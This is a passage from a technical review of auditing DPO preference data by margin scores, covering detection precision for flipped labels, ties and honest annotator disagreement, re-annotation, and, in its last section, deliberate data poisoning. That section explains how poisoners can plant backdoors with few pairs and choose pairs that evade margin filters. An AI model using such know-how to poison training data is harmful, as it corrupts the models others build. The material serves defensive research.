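Natural errors in UltraFeedback could make the true precision higher than measured. If 10% of the original labels were wrong, and these errors were as easy to detect as random flips, the measured rates at 20% flips would correspond to a true precision of 56% instead of 40%. The second assumption is doubtful, because people tend to make mistakes on harder pairs.

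### What happens when flips are rare

With 20% of labels flipped, the measured detection rate is 0.307 and the false-flag rate is 0.114. In a dataset of 10,000 pairs, the audit would therefore flag 614 of the 2,000 flipped pairs and 912 of the 8,000 sound ones. Dropping all 1,526 would remove 15% of the data and reduce the share of wrong labels from 20% to 16.4%. An auditor may face a dataset with far fewer wrong labels than the 20% used in this experiment.

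In a hypothetical set of 10,000 pairs with only 2% of the labels flipped, the audit would flag 61 of the 200 flipped pairs and 1,117 of the 9,800 sound ones, so its precision would be about 5%. This calculation assumes that the audit flags flipped and sound pairs at the same rates as before. A reviewer who read all 1,178 flagged pairs would find 61 flips, compared with about 24 in a random sample of the same size.

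Applying the same arithmetic to the other experiments shows how much their precision owes to the flip rate:

| Experiment | Flips in the experiment | Measured precision | Precision at 2% flips (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RW-DPO, simulated clear-cut flips | 5–10% | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| Hölder-DPO, film sentiment, γ = 2 | 40% | 0.93 | 0.29 |
| RW-DPO, UltraFeedback | 20% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

The first two experiments have nearly the same measured precision, but Hölder-DPO's precision depends much more on a high flip rate. A stricter threshold helps only a little on UltraFeedback. In the normal-curve model with a flip rate of 2%, flagging only pairs more than two spreads below zero gives a precision of 10% and finds just 10 of the 200 flips.

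### Conflicting results on PLC-DPO

Cho and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.731 in their test with 20% of labels flipped. In that test, PLC-DPO's average weight on the flipped state was 0.473 for flipped pairs and 0.197 for the rest. Luo and colleagues trained PLC-DPO themselves and found no separation. The average weight the loss put on the reversed label was 0.99, 1.00 and 1.02 times as large for flipped pairs as for sound pairs at flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%.

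The two tests differ in several ways:

| | Cho and colleagues | Luo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Not stated for this test | Qwen, 1.5 billion parameters |
| Training data | Full UltraFeedback training set | 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs |
| Training length | One epoch | Two epochs |
| When they took the scores | During training | After training, from the final model |
| Score | Weight on the flipped state | That weight multiplied by the strength of the correction |

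The most important difference seems to be when the scores were taken. Cho and colleagues' scores come from a single epoch, so they resemble those of a held-out audit. Luo and colleagues' test used the final model, which had already trained on every label twice, and that can make flipped labels look correct.

Luo and colleagues report that, with 20% of labels flipped, the final PLC-DPO policy was 62.7% accurate on separate clean pairs, so it had learned something about preferences. It should therefore contradict flipped labels more often than correct ones on pairs it has never seen. If it does not do so on the training pairs, training on those labels probably removed the difference.

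However, memorisation is not a fully satisfying explanation. RW-DPO's flags still worked in the second epoch, after the model had trained on each pair once, and one more pass at a lower learning rate seems unlikely to have erased the difference so completely. A mistake in the recomputation, such as matching margins to the wrong pairs, would also give ratios of almost exactly 1. Scoring the same PLC-DPO run during and after training would show which explanation is right.

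The comparison also doesn't show that RW-DPO is better at finding flips. Luo and colleagues took RW-DPO's weights from the second epoch, before training ended, but scored PLC-DPO on the final model. When both scores come from training, the methods look similar. At 20% flips, RW-DPO's average correction was 3.0 times as large on flipped pairs as on sound ones, and Cho and colleagues' figures give a ratio of 2.4 for PLC-DPO. The normal-curve model of RW-DPO's margins implies an AUROC of about 0.69, close to 0.731. An AUROC of about 0.7 is therefore a reasonable estimate for random flips in UltraFeedback if the auditor scores the pairs before the model has fitted their labels.

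Another experiment in Cho and colleagues' paper doesn't fit that estimate. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on data with what they call hard-pair corruption and measured how well the flipped weight ranks the altered pairs:

| Labels flipped | AUROC | Average flipped weight, altered pairs | Average flipped weight, other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.293 | 0.074 | 0.275 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.179 | 0.354 |
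| 20% | 0.493 | 0.401 | 0.421 |
| 30% | 0.592 | 0.554 | 0.434 |

At flip rates of 5% and 10%, the AUROC is worse than chance, meaning that PLC-DPO tended to rate the flipped labels as more reliable than the untouched ones. At 20% it is 0.493, compared with 0.731 in the other test at the same flip rate, and Cho and colleagues don't explain the difference. They caution that the measure is rough because the untouched pairs contain natural errors. But natural errors alone would pull the AUROC towards 0.5, so they don't account for it falling far below that at 5% and 10%.

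The choice of which pairs to flip may explain this result. The paper's description of noise injection covers only uniformly random swaps and doesn't define a hard pair. Suppose the flipped pairs were those whose original labels agreed least with the model. Reversing such a label makes it agree with the model, so the pair looks correctly labelled. As the flip rate rises, the selection has to include easier pairs, whose reversed labels do contradict the model, so the AUROC should rise, as it does in the table. If this guess is right, a margin audit can be worse than random guessing at finding flips on pairs that the model already gets wrong.

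### Win rates do not measure detection

Many papers on noisy preferences flip labels but judge a method only by the quality of the trained policy. Luo and colleagues' results show why this is weak evidence that the method found the flips. They measured win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, as judged by a reward model, so a score of 50 means that a policy is as good as clean-label DPO. They also compared two methods that know the overall flip rate but treat all pairs alike. One, cDPO, softens every label, and the other, rDPO, corrects the loss for the expected number of flips. These are averages over flip rates of 10%, 20% and 30%:

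| Method | Win rate (%) | Accuracy on clean held-out pairs (%) | Share of correction on flipped pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 40.7 | 65.2 | – |
| cDPO | 36.8 | 66.2 | – |
| rDPO | 45.3 | 64.6 | – |
| PLC-DPO | 54.0 | 62.4 | 20 |
| RW-DPO | 54.1 | 63.0 | 40 |

RW-DPO and PLC-DPO have practically the same win rate, despite a large measured difference in which pairs they flag. Luo and colleagues found that 40% of RW-DPO's correction falls on flipped pairs, while PLC-DPO spreads its correction evenly. Part of this difference may come from the timing of the scores.

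Both methods also score above 50, which is clean-label DPO's score by definition. Finding and reversing every flip would only restore the original dataset, so it can't explain the part of the score above 50. Correcting natural errors in UltraFeedback might, since both methods also beat DPO when Luo and colleagues flipped no labels, with 53.8% for PLC-DPO and 52.8% for RW-DPO. Limiting large margins could also help.

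The trend across flip rates is also hard to explain if RW-DPO works by detecting flipped labels. It missed about 70% of the flips whether 10% or 30% of labels were flipped, so roughly three times as many errors went uncorrected at the higher rate. A method that depended on finding flips should have done worse there, but RW-DPO's win rate rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, an increase within the variation between seeds.

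Higher accuracy on held-out pairs didn't mean a higher win rate either. cDPO and plain DPO had the highest accuracy but the lowest win rates. Accuracy matters more to an auditor, because an audit depends on how well a model ranks existing responses, not how well it writes new ones. The policy with the highest win rate in this table could therefore be worse for auditing than plain DPO.

Cho and colleagues' tests with flipped labels have the same limitation. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Vicuna, a set of 80 test prompts, PLC-DPO's win rate against clean-label DPO rose from 66.9% with 5% of labels flipped to 71.3% with 20% flipped. More wrong labels should not improve a policy, so a difference of this size is probably due to chance. With 80 prompts, one changed verdict moves the win rate by 1.25 points.

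They also flipped labels in two other datasets and compared each policy with DPO trained on the same corrupted data. On Nectar-60k, PLC-DPO scored 50.0% against DPO with no flips and 72.3% with 30% of labels flipped. Scores rise partly because DPO itself gets worse as more labels are flipped. ROPO, which drops pairs but never reverses their labels, rose from 25.9% to 69.3% and tied with PLC-DPO at 56.5% when 20% were flipped. On ORPO-mix-40k with 20% flipped, ROPO scored slightly higher than PLC-DPO, at 62.0% and 60.5% respectively. Reversing labels therefore had no clear advantage over dropping pairs on these noisy datasets.

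*CompassDPO* (2026), the revised version of the wDPO paper, randomly flips up to 30% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of safety preferences. All the methods got worse as the flip rate rose, and CompassDPO had the best overall results at every rate. The paper attributes this advantage both to weakening updates that conflict with the margin and to limiting the largest updates, though only the weakening depends on telling which labels are wrong.

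## Unaltered data: wrong labels, ties and disagreement

An auditor of a real dataset has no record of which labels are wrong, and the margin alone can't separate mistakes from ties or from sincere choices that most annotators would disagree with. Somebody has to judge the flagged pairs by another standard to learn what the audit has caught.

### Standards for judging a flagged pair

The most direct standard is repeated annotation, in which several people label the same pair. It shows how divided people are, but only roughly when there are few labels. If 20% of annotators prefer the other response, four annotators will still all agree 41% of the time. Annotators can also share a mistake, such as believing a confident false answer.

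An expert can settle whether an answer is correct by checking facts or running code, but expertise helps less when the preference depends on taste or on what the user wanted. Lee, Han and colleagues (2025), in *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, read pairs from HH with extreme margins. In one, a user asks about the background of the singer Bessie Smith. The chosen response offers links to Wikipedia, and the rejected one tells her life story. They consider this label close to flipped because the chosen response doesn't do what the user asked. But the life story is garbled and parts of it look invented, so an annotator who noticed could reasonably prefer the links.

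A separate reward model is the easiest standard to apply, since it can score every pair in a dataset. However, it was also trained on preference labels that may be wrong, and it makes errors of its own.

### Disputes with a second model

Cho and colleagues tested PLC-DPO on unaltered labels by comparing the labels of 8,000 held-out UltraFeedback pairs with rankings from Skywork-Reward-V2, another team's reward model. The ranking was opposite to the label for 22.9% of the pairs, or about 1,830. PLC-DPO's flip score, the weight it gives to the flipped state, predicted these disagreements with an AUROC of 0.779. If the flip scores of pairs with and without disagreements followed normal curves of equal width, flagging the 800 highest scores would find about 510 disagreements, compared with 183 among 800 random pairs.

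This is somewhat better than the 0.731 for planted flips. One reason may be that a second model's disagreements with the labels depend on the content of the responses, as the policy's margins do, while random flips don't.

When the reward model and a label disagree, either could be wrong. If the reward model were always right, 22.9% of the labels would be wrong, and if the labels were always right, none would be. If the two instead made independent errors at the same rate, each would be wrong on 13.2% of the pairs, and only half of the disagreements would come from a wrong label. Both would be wrong on another 1.7% of pairs, where they would agree.

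Ties could also account for much of the AUROC. Suppose 40% of the pairs are tied, and the reward model disputes half of the tied labels and 5% of the others. The overall dispute rate would be 23%, close to the measured one. A score that ranked every tied pair above every clear one, but ordered the pairs within each group at random, would then reach an AUROC of 0.80. No real score separates ties so cleanly, but a flip score can predict disputes well by finding ties.

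If the policy and the reward model both contradict a label, their agreement would be strong evidence that the label is wrong only if their errors were unrelated. If both favour long answers, both will contradict a correct label that favours a short one. Their agreement is stronger evidence when they learned from different labellers and the pair has an answer that someone can check.

Skywork-Reward-V2 was also the judge for most of PLC-DPO's win rates on unaltered data, which affects how we read them. If PLC-DPO weakens or reverses labels that conflict with this reward model's scores, the resulting policy should score higher whether or not the labels were wrong. When Cho and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation of their 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as judge, PLC-DPO still beat plain DPO, but by less. Its win rate was 61.3% on Vicuna, compared with 76.9% under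 the reward model, and 56.8% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 61.4%. Claude judged only 200 of the 805 AlpacaEval 2 prompts, and its ties, which counted as half a win, may explain some of the difference.

### Tied pairs with large margins

UltraFeedback allows a more direct test for ties, because it includes GPT-4's scores for each response. Cho and colleagues compared the 20% of held-out pairs with the smallest score gaps and the 20% with the largest. As expected, the close pairs had higher tie scores and smaller margins.

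They then built a set of 12,012 pairs, of which 3,567 had two responses with equal GPT-4 scores and a randomly assigned label. A PLC-DPO model trained on the original UltraFeedback data gave them these average weights:

| State | Equal-score pairs | Other pairs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.711 | 0.789 | 0.659 |
| Flipped | 0.194 | 0.127 | 0.659 |
| Tied | 0.094 | 0.084 | 0.619 |

Equal-score pairs look more like flipped labels than other pairs do, and the flip score identifies them better than the score designed for ties. If an auditor flagged the tenth of this set with the highest flip scores, about 53% of the flagged pairs would be equal-score pairs, compared with 30% of the whole set, again assuming normal curves. Those pairs have no better response to switch to, at least by GPT-4's scores, so a reviewer would not find a clear mistake in them.

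The tie score works well only if ties have margins close to the average that PLC-DPO subtracts, while the flip score requires only that ties have lower margins than sound pairs. Ties will often have lower margins, because a randomly assigned label has an even chance of contradicting whatever slight preference the model has.

*On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) shows how far from zero the margins of ties can be. For each Chinese sentence, the researchers sampled 32 English translations and scored them with BLEURT, an automatic measure of translation quality. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two different translations with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on clear pairs alone, or on clear and tied pairs together, and measured margins on new sentences. With β = 0.1, the means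 and standard deviations were:

| Training data | Margin on clear pairs | Margin on tied pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Clear pairs only | 8.2 ± 12.0 | 0.7 ± 13.2 |
| Clear and tied pairs | 2.4 ± 3.3 | 0.4 ± 4.8 |

The average margin on tied pairs is near zero in both rows, but individual margins aren't. The model trained on clear pairs gave most tied labels a probability close to 0 or 1. Its training data contained no tied pairs, so even small differences between two translations produced a strong preference.

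We can estimate how many ties this affects from a second test, in which the researchers used the margins to classify pairs as clear or tied. One of their rules, based on a statistical model by Rao and Kupper, in effect classifies a pair as tied if its margin is between about −0.85 and 0.85. When the model had trained only on clear pairs, the rule correctly classified just 33% of the tied pairs, so about two thirds had margins outside that range. If these split evenly between positive and negative, about a third of all ties had margins below −0.85, and an auditor could easily mistake them for flipped labels. Including ties in the training data raised the rule's accuracy on tied pairs to 62%.

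The developers of Llama 3 discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO. An auditing model trained this way may produce large, meaningless margins on a dataset that still contains ties. An auditor can test for this by scoring a few hundred pairs that people have judged equal and looking at the spread of the margins.

Removing low-margin pairs can still improve a policy. In the same work, the researchers had no quality scores for the TL;DR summaries, so they trained a DPO model on the full dataset and treated the pair with the smallest margin for each prompt as tied. Dropping these pairs, about 15% of the data, led to better summaries. Nobody checked how many were ties and how many had wrong labels, though the difference may not have mattered for summary quality.

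### Why annotators differ

Most of these tests use labels from a single source. UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so a disputed label in it is a disagreement between models. Studying human disagreement requires a dataset that keeps several people's answers to the same pair.

*Diverging Preferences* (Michael Zhang, Zhilin Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined such datasets and sorted the reasons for disagreement into four groups. Annotators may interpret an underspecified prompt differently. They may also disagree about style, such as how long or detailed an answer should be, or about whether the model should have refused the request. The fourth group is annotation errors, which accounted for less than half of the disagreements. The paper also found that standard reward models don't distinguish pairs on which all annotators agree from pairs on which only a majority agrees. A reward model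 used to settle a disputed label will therefore usually favour one response even if people are divided.

Cho and colleagues applied PLC-DPO to MultiPref, a dataset with several annotators per pair, without training on it. They divided the pairs by how the annotators had voted:

| Annotators' votes | Pairs | Average tie score |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 4,413 | 0.081 |
| Divided | 4,774 | 0.090 |
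| Most often a tie | 1,274 | 0.100 |

The order is right, but the differences are very small. Cho and colleagues report p < 10⁻¹⁵ for both differences from the unanimous group, but with this many pairs, even a score that separates the groups poorly can reach that level. If they used the same rank test as for the equal-score pairs, an AUROC of about 0.55 would be enough for the divided group and 0.57 for the tie-majority group. They don't report the actual AUROC or how widely the scores varied within each group.

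They also don't report flip scores for MultiPref, which would be more useful to an auditor. The tie score shows whether the model treats a divided pair as undecided, while the flip score on the minority's labels would show whether it treats an honest minority as mistaken. If a divided pair gets a large margin in favour of the majority's response, its tie score will be low and the minority's label will look flipped. The tie score rose only slightly, so many divided pairs could still have margins like this.

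Annotators disagreed on more than half of the pairs in MultiPref. If other human datasets are similar, honest disagreement could easily be more common than error, and an audit that treats every contradiction as an error would often be wrong.

### The dispute over margin as a measure of quality

Several methods use margins to decide which pairs to weight more heavily in training, but they are based on different assumptions about what a large margin means. β-DPO (2024) treats it as a sign of a large quality gap between the two responses. It raises β when the margins in a batch are large, to keep the policy closer to the reference model.

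Lee and colleagues argue that margins don't reliably measure this gap. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on HH and looked for counterexamples among the pairs with extreme margins. The Bessie Smith pair, whose label is doubtful, had a margin of +88.0. A pair about baking baguettes had a margin of −43.2, although its label is easy to defend. The chosen response gives a recipe, though a bad one with no yeast, while the rejected response recommends a guide without supplying it. A filter that removed pairs with negative margins would drop the baguette pair and keep the Bessie Smith pair.

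Length may explain part of both cases. In each pair, the response with the lower implicit reward is much longer than the other, and summed log-ratios can fall further for longer responses. But length can't be the whole explanation, because a third example, about sore gums, has a long chosen response and a margin of +30.4. These examples are hand-picked extremes, so they show that large errors occur but not how often.

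Lee and colleagues propose ε-DPO, which adjusts β separately for each pair. It raises β where it estimates that a slightly higher value would separate the two responses better. Those pairs had smaller margins on average, so ε-DPO tends to raise β where β-DPO would lower it. Both methods still beat plain DPO. On AlpacaEval 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the length-controlled win rates were 40.3% for DPO, 43.4% for β-DPO and 46.4% for ε-DPO. The DPO and β-DPO figures come from earlier papers.

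Methods that select pairs disagree just as much:

| Method | Pairs kept | Auditing model |
|---|---|---|
| SeRA | The 70% with the highest margins | The policy, trained on the same data |
| LossDiff-IRM | A middle range, 52–64% of the data | The policy, after a short run on the same data |
| Difficulty-based selection | The 10% with the lowest margins | A separate aligned model |

Qi and colleagues use the last of these, and their method beat training on all the data in more than 67.5% of their tests. They prefer small margins because the model is most uncertain at a margin of zero, so the label should carry the most information there, and because low margins produce larger gradients.

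These reasons agree for positive margins but conflict for negative ones. At a margin of −4, the model's implied probability that the label is wrong is close to 1. Its uncertainty, measured by entropy, is therefore only 0.09, compared with a maximum of 0.69 at zero, but the gradient weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.98. Their signed ranking follows the gradient argument, so the pairs it puts first have the largest effect on training, which is helpful if their labels are right and harmful if they are wrong. Deng and colleagues found that training on the lowest-margin pairs gave far worse results than training on random ones, so whether this method works probably depends on the dataset and the auditing model.

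Zhang and colleagues measured more directly which pairs help. They estimated each pair's influence, meaning how much a training step on it would reduce the loss on a separate validation set, by comparing the direction of the pair's gradient with the average direction for the validation pairs. They scored 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, split them into thirds by score, and continued DPO training on each third.

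Training on the third of pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on test pairs and pushed their average margin below zero. The middle third steadily improved both loss and margin. The highest third eventually did harm too, because the model overfitted to a few pairs. Influence and margin were correlated (r = 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model), so the pairs with the lowest margins were often among the harmful ones.

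This supports leaving such pairs out of that training run, but it doesn't show that their labels are wrong. The validation labels came from the same source as the training labels. An honest minority label conflicts with the average validation pair just as a flipped label does, so it also gets low influence.

The pairs that LossDiff-IRM dropped still had some training value. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained only on dropped pairs beat its starting point on AlpacaEval with a win rate of 61.2%, compared with 78.4% after training on all the pairs and 87.1% after training on the selected ones. A Qwen model of similar size, trained the same way, had a win rate of 58.3% on AlpacaEval but only 46.9% on Vicuna. If most of the dropped labels had been wrong, we would expect both models to do worse than their starting points. This evidence is indirect, because the method drops pairs with very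 high margins as well as those with very low ones.

Zhang and colleagues also found that different models select different pairs, with more overlap within a model family than between families, and they conclude that the quality of a preference pair depends on the model. Gao and colleagues reached a similar view after finding that their larger model benefited from difficult pairs that hurt a smaller model's performance. But whether an annotator clicked the wrong response doesn't depend on the model, so a score that predicts which pairs will help a particular model measures something other than label error, even if the two often coincide.

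### A defensible pair that a filter would drop

Another example from Lee and colleagues shows the kind of pair an audit can remove. A user asks how to measure belly fat. The chosen response asks whether the user wants a percentage, a total amount or the distribution of fat in the body. The rejected response offers to discuss what to measure and monitor, what weight is acceptable, and which habits might reduce belly fat. Neither response explains how to measure it.

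Either choice is reasonable. Someone who wants a precise measurement may like being asked which kind, while someone mainly trying to lose weight may prefer the broader discussion. The prompt doesn't say which user is asking, so this is an underspecified task of the sort *Diverging Preferences* describes.

The margin was −12.0, which taken literally means that about one annotator in 163,000 would make the recorded choice. That can't be right for two vague answers of similar quality. Any filter with a cutoff near zero would drop the pair, and a method that reverses strongly contradicted labels might teach the model the opposite preference.

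Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs like this one, and 40% of annotators would rather be asked what they mean. If the auditing model has learned the majority's preference, those annotators' 400 labels all have negative margins, and a filter at zero removes them. The remaining 600 labels are unanimous, so a policy trained on them gets no evidence that anyone wanted to be asked.

Such losses fall unevenly on annotators. Suppose one annotator in five contradicts the auditing model on 30% of pairs, and the others do so on 10%. Dropping all the contradictions reduces the first group's share of the data only from 20% to about 16%, but every label left from that group agrees with the model, so the group no longer has any influence on the questions where its preferences differed from the model's.

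Filtering can remove majority preferences as well as minority ones. An auditing model trained on UltraFeedback has learned GPT-4's preferences. If an auditor uses it to filter human labels and GPT-4 would have disagreed with most of the annotators, the filter can remove the majority's choice.

If a dataset records who labelled each pair, the auditor can count how often each annotator's labels are flagged and look for groups with high rates. An annotator with a high rate may be careless or have unusual preferences. Showing them some of the same pairs again helps to distinguish the two, because a careless annotator will often change the answer, while one with unusual preferences will mostly repeat it.

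### Re-annotating instead of deleting

A natural response to these problems is to use the margin only to choose which pairs people should review again. An audit with modest precision is still useful for this, because a wrong flag wastes some reviewing time but doesn't change the data. Flagging 5% of UltraFeedback's 61,135 pairs and collecting five new labels for each would take about 15,300 judgements, compared with 306,000 for the whole dataset.

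New labels don't settle every case, though. Suppose the auditor treats the original label as an error if at least four of five new annotators contradict it, or at least nine of ten. The chance of that verdict depends on the kind of pair:

| Original label | At least 4 of 5 contradict | At least 9 of 10 contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Flipped, 5% of annotators honestly agree with it | 98% | 91% |
| Honest, from a 10% minority | 92% | 74% |
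| Honest, from a 30% minority | 53% | 15% |
| Arbitrary, on a tied pair | 19% | 1% |

With ten labels per pair, an auditor will keep most honest labels from a 30% minority but overrule most of those from a 10% minority. Other people's labels can't show whether the original one was a slip, so the auditor also has to ask the original annotator to label the pair again or give reasons. An annotator who says "I want it to check what I mean first" is expressing a preference, while one who says "I misread the second answer" is reporting an error.

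The auditor can also keep a disputed pair in the dataset and label it with the share of people who prefer each response. If seven of ten people prefer one response, DPO weights the losses for the two directions by 0.7 and 0.3. wDPO also mixes the two losses, but it takes the weights from the model's own margins instead of from people's votes. A policy trained this way is still a single compromise for everyone, so developers who want to serve both groups also need to keep the individual votes.

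Reviewers should be able to label a pair as a tie. Plain DPO does worse when its training data includes ties, but *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* tested two variants that accept ties as a third label. When trained on data with ties, both variants performed about as well as DPO trained on clear pairs alone and stayed closer to the reference model.

Reviewers who see the original label or the margin may defer to it, so the auditor should hide both and randomize the order of the two responses. A random sample of unflagged pairs, mixed in with the flagged ones, gives the auditor a baseline. If reviewers overturn 15% of the flagged labels and 12% of the unflagged ones, flagging finds mistakes only slightly better than random selection would, however many mistakes the flagged pairs contain. The new annotators should come from the same population as the original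 ones, or from the people who will use the model. Otherwise re-annotation can remove a minority's preferences from the data, just as a filter would.

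## Deliberate poisoning and poisoners who know the filter

A margin audit tests whether a pair's label contradicts the auditing model's preference. Accidental errors often do, because nobody chose them with the model in mind. A poisoner chooses which pairs to alter or plant, and can do damage with pairs whose labels don't contradict the model.

### What poison does to the margin

The simplest way to poison preference data is to reverse the label on an existing pair. Labels that a poisoner reverses at random are about as easy to detect as the random flips in Luo and colleagues' UltraFeedback experiment, where the audit flagged about 31% of the flips and 11% of the sound pairs.

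A poisoner who chooses which pairs to flip can be harder to catch, because a flip's effect on training does not depend only on the margin. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, analyse log-linear policies, in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant for the prompt. Reversing a label then shifts the pair's gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the margin. Two responses can differ greatly in their features and still have a margin near zero, because the weighted differences cancel out. Flipping such a pair shifts the gradient a lot, but ranking by margin places the pair among the ties.

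Poisoned pairs with correct labels, or with plausible labels on near ties, contain no clear contradiction for the audit to detect. They do damage through some other feature that their chosen responses share.

*The Alignment Illusion* (2025) comes closest to testing a margin filter on such pairs, although it studies text-to-image models. Three annotators who did not know about the attack judged each of 120 poisoned pairs, and their combined verdict matched the poisoner's intended label on 92%. The filter scored each pair by the reward gap between its two images, using a separate reward model trained on clean data. Its AUROC was 0.670, but at a threshold that flagged 5% of clean pairs, it caught only 4.5% of poisoned ones. The poisoned pairs tended to have smaller gaps than clean pairs, but few had gaps small enough to be flagged. If 200 of 10,000 pairs were poisoned, this filter would flag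 9 poisoned pairs and 490 clean ones, which is slightly worse than picking pairs at random.

Planted pairs that follow a consistent pattern can have high margins if the auditing model learns the pattern early, because no honest label contradicts it. Disagreement among honest annotators limits the margins of sound pairs. A filter that favours low loss then keeps the planted pairs and drops sound ones. If 2% of the pairs are planted and the filter keeps the 70% with the highest margins, including all the planted ones, the planted share rises to 2.9%.

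### How poison changes the auditing model

A poisoner needs very few pairs to change what the auditing model prefers on a narrow subject. Suppose a dataset has 300 pairs about a certain medicine, and 240 of the labels favour cautious advice. The learned margin for caution is log(240/60) = 1.4. If a poisoner adds 200 pairs that favour bold advice, the count becomes 240 against 260 and the margin falls to −0.08. The audit now gives negative margins to the 240 labels that favour caution. Those 200 pairs would be only 0.3% of a dataset the size of UltraFeedback.

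Held-out scoring does not solve this, because with five random parts, each model still trains on about 160 of the 200 planted pairs and learns the same preference. Splitting the data by contributor would keep a poisoner's pairs out of the training data for the model that scores them, as long as the poisoner used only one account.

The best measurement of this contamination comes from image classification. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that alters 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They checked whether each image's label agreed with the labels of its nearest neighbours, and changed only the network that determined which images counted as near. On one pair of classes the results were:

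| Network used to find neighbours | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Classifier trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 |
| Public image model that used no labels | 0.967 |
| Same classifier trained on clean labels | 0.995 |

The classifiers in the first and last rows differ only in their training labels, so the poison accounts for nearly all of the lost accuracy. This check isn't a margin audit, but a margin depends even more directly on the labels the model has learned.

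Poisoned items can also make each other harder to detect without any training. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested detectors for poisoned passages among the documents that a language model retrieves to answer a question. Two scores that compare the documents with each other had an AUROC of 0.999 when one passage was poisoned and 0.46 when five were, probably because several similar passages no longer stand out. A third score's AUROC fell to 0.000 with five, so it ranked every poisoned case as less suspicious than every clean one.

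Rare poison is hard to filter out even with an uncontaminated auditing model. *SAFER* (2025) cites work by Pathmanathan and colleagues in which poisoning as little as 0.5% of the preference data used for DPO planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt switches on. If a filter detected such poison as well as it detects random flips in UltraFeedback, it would flag about 15 of 50 poisoned pairs in a dataset of 10,000, along with about 1,130 sound ones, so only 1.3% of the flagged pairs would be poisoned. Dropping the flagged pairs would remove 11% of the data and lower the poison's share only from 0.5% to 0.4%.

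### Tests on poisoned preference data

A search found no studies that rank deliberately poisoned DPO pairs by their own margin or loss, though one may exist. For now, the case for or against a margin audit of poisoned data rests on the reasoning above and a few related experiments.

*RLHFPoison* (2023) tested a loss filter on a reward model rather than on DPO. The attack used poisoned labels to make the final model write longer answers. Dropping the 5% of training examples with the highest loss reduced this effect but made the model's answers more harmful. The filter may have removed correct safety labels that the reward model had not yet learned, since these also have high loss.

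*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisoned the DPO training of models that answer questions about images, using pairs whose labels were all correct. It tested three filters that look for outliers among image features, but no filter based on margin or loss. When set to drop 10% of the data, the best filter removed 8.5% or 12.9% of the poison, depending on which image model supplied the features, and the other two removed less than 1%. Dropping pairs at random would remove about 10%. The poisoned images therefore did not stand out, but we can't infer from these results how the pairs would rank by margin.

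### The case for filtering anyway

A weak filter still has some value if it forces a poisoner to work harder. It removes some of the pairs that contradict the auditing model, so the poisoner must plant more of them or switch to pairs that the model agrees with. Suppose a filter removes a share d of the poison and a share f of the sound pairs. To keep the same ratio of poison to sound data, a poisoner who doesn't adapt must plant

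(1 − f) / (1 − d)

times as many pairs. For random flips in UltraFeedback this is 0.89/0.69, or about 1.3. A filter that removed 98% of the poison and 5% of the sound data would raise the number nearly fifty times.

Theoretical work gives this argument some support. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) derive upper and lower bounds on how many planted pairs it takes to bring a DPO or RLHF model close to a policy of the poisoner's choice, in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*. They assume the poisoner can create pairs with any combination of features, so a filter that rules out some combinations can't reduce the number of pairs needed, provided it removes no sound data. But real filters do remove sound pairs, including some that would have counteracted the poison.

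The argument comes from research on data sanitisation, which removes suspicious points before training, and on certified defences, which bound the damage any attack of a given size can do. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) bounds the harm to a classifier when the defender first removes outliers. Koh and colleagues (2022) later showed that attackers can beat data-poisoning defences on simple classification tasks, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) note in *Phantom Transfer*. Removing outliers restricts which points an attacker can use, but the permitted points may still do enough damage.

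Yang, Xu and Lai's paper comes closest to a certified defence for DPO. The effect of flipping a label depends only on the difference between the two responses' features, so Yang and colleagues can calculate it before training without knowing which labels are wrong. Their method, Trim-K, removes the K pairs whose reversal would have the largest effect. The size of this effect is the same whichever response the label favours, so Trim-K, unlike a margin audit, isn't designed to identify reversed labels. They then bound how far training can drift from training on clean data under any attack with at most K flips.

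Trimming was tested on a dataset of 160,000 pairs with 30% of the labels reversed, by measuring how far the trained policy diverged from one trained on clean labels. When the reversed labels were on the pairs with the largest potential effect, trimming cut this divergence from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack aimed at a particular target policy, trimming combined with a penalty on large changes gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the penalty alone. The first result is the best case for trimming, because the attack reversed exactly the pairs that trimming removes.

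The guarantee covers only log-linear policies and reversed labels, so it does not apply to new pairs that a poisoner adds. The defender must choose a number K at least as large as the number of flips, and a cautiously high K discards more sound data. With few flips, discarding this data can do more harm than the attack would have. The simplest version of the bound also does not show that trimming helps. By the same reasoning, the gradient error of plain DPO under K flips is at most the sum of the K largest effects divided by the number of pairs, and the bound for Trim-K includes this sum plus further terms. Trimming has a better guarantee only if removing the K pairs changes the clean gradient much less than this bound allows.

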